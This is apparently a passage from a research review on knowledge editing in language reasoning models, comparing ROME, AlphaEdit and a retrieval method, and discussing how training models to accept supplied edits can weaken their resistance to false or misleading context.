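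Editing methods of this kind make the new answer likely immediately after the question. A reasoning model keeps writing past that point, and with each further sentence its other knowledge may override the edit. Clovis wasn't the old answer, however. Eteocles is the son of Oedipus in Greek myth, while Dagobert and Clovis were both Frankish kings. The edit apparently led the model to Frankish history but didn't make it keep the new name. Ren and colleagues describe several cases like this but don't count them.

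Their overall scores show that the problem is common. The table compares Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), the retrieval method described earlier, with two methods that change the model's weights. "Consequences" covers questions that require reasoning from the new fact.

| Method | New fact, one edit | Consequences, one edit | New fact, many edits | Consequences, many edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
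| ROME | 36.0 | 18.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.0 | 8.9 | 46.0 | 7.6 |
| SCR | 85.0 | 41.9 | 90.0 | 45.3 |

ROME also destroyed the model's ability to solve maths problems after 100 edits, but AlphaEdit left it almost unchanged, so a general loss of reasoning ability can't explain AlphaEdit's low scores. Many of the edits are absurd enough that rejecting them would be reasonable, but SCR was given the same edits and did far better.

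Older tests missed these failures because they never required the model to write its own chain of thought. They fed it the correct answer token by token and checked whether it predicted each next token. Huang and colleagues found that methods scoring near 100% on such tests could score 0% when a judge read the model's freely written reasoning. Several of the methods also broke the model's format for separating reasoning from answers.

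More recent methods try to make edits available throughout a chain. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) adjusts the components that a model uses in multi-step reasoning as well as those that recall the single fact. *EngramEdit* (2026) puts updates in a memory that the model consults as it writes, so naming a subject in an intermediate step can bring up the new fact about it. It outperformed other editing methods on *MQuAKE* questions of up to four steps, with and without a written chain. Weight editing may therefore fail more because of where a method puts the new fact than because of any general limit.

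### The cost of obedience

Every edit in the Reason-KE training set is invented, and training rewards the model for accepting it. The model learns from the irrelevant facts to ignore information that doesn't bear on the question, but it gets no training in rejecting relevant claims that are false. Neither paper tests how the trained models respond to false context.

Huang and colleagues trained models more directly to follow the supplied text. When the text contradicted a picture, their reward gave full marks to a chain of thought that described the picture, used a word such as "however" and then followed the text. In one example, the picture shows the central library of Mexico's national university, but the text calls it Brasenose College, Oxford. Following the picture would give the factually correct answer, but the training teaches the model to follow the text.

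Training made the model worse at ignoring irrelevant edits. Before training, it kept them out of its reasoning and answers on 84.5% of unrelated image questions. This fell to 50.1% after supervised training and rose to only 68.1% after reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues attribute the decline to the search component supplying the wrong facts, but the untrained model ignored irrelevant edits more often, even though they were placed directly in its prompt.

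Following context and resisting false context can conflict even without such training. *When Context Misleads* (2026) found that larger Qwen3 base models learned better from examples in the prompt but were worse at resisting misleading ones. On the paper's test, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the answer that fits reality only 13.56% of the time. Conversely, Bi and colleagues found that every method they tested for making a model state its stored knowledge more accurately also made it worse at using edits. With one method, Llama-2-7B-Chat's accuracy on edited questions when it wrote a chain of thought fell from 82.5% to 26.5%.

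Training on both genuine and false information may reduce this drawback. *Beyond Belief* (2026) found that training a model only on genuine requests made it more willing to act in tasks such as making payments and submitting forms. Its training set against misinformation therefore pairs 249 false messages, which the model should decline to act on, with 249 genuine counterparts. The same design would suit updates, with the model rewarded only for accepting true updates from reliable sources and rejecting false ones from unreliable sources. The true and false versions would need to match in style and subject, or the model could learn to recognise the false ones by their wording without weighing the source.
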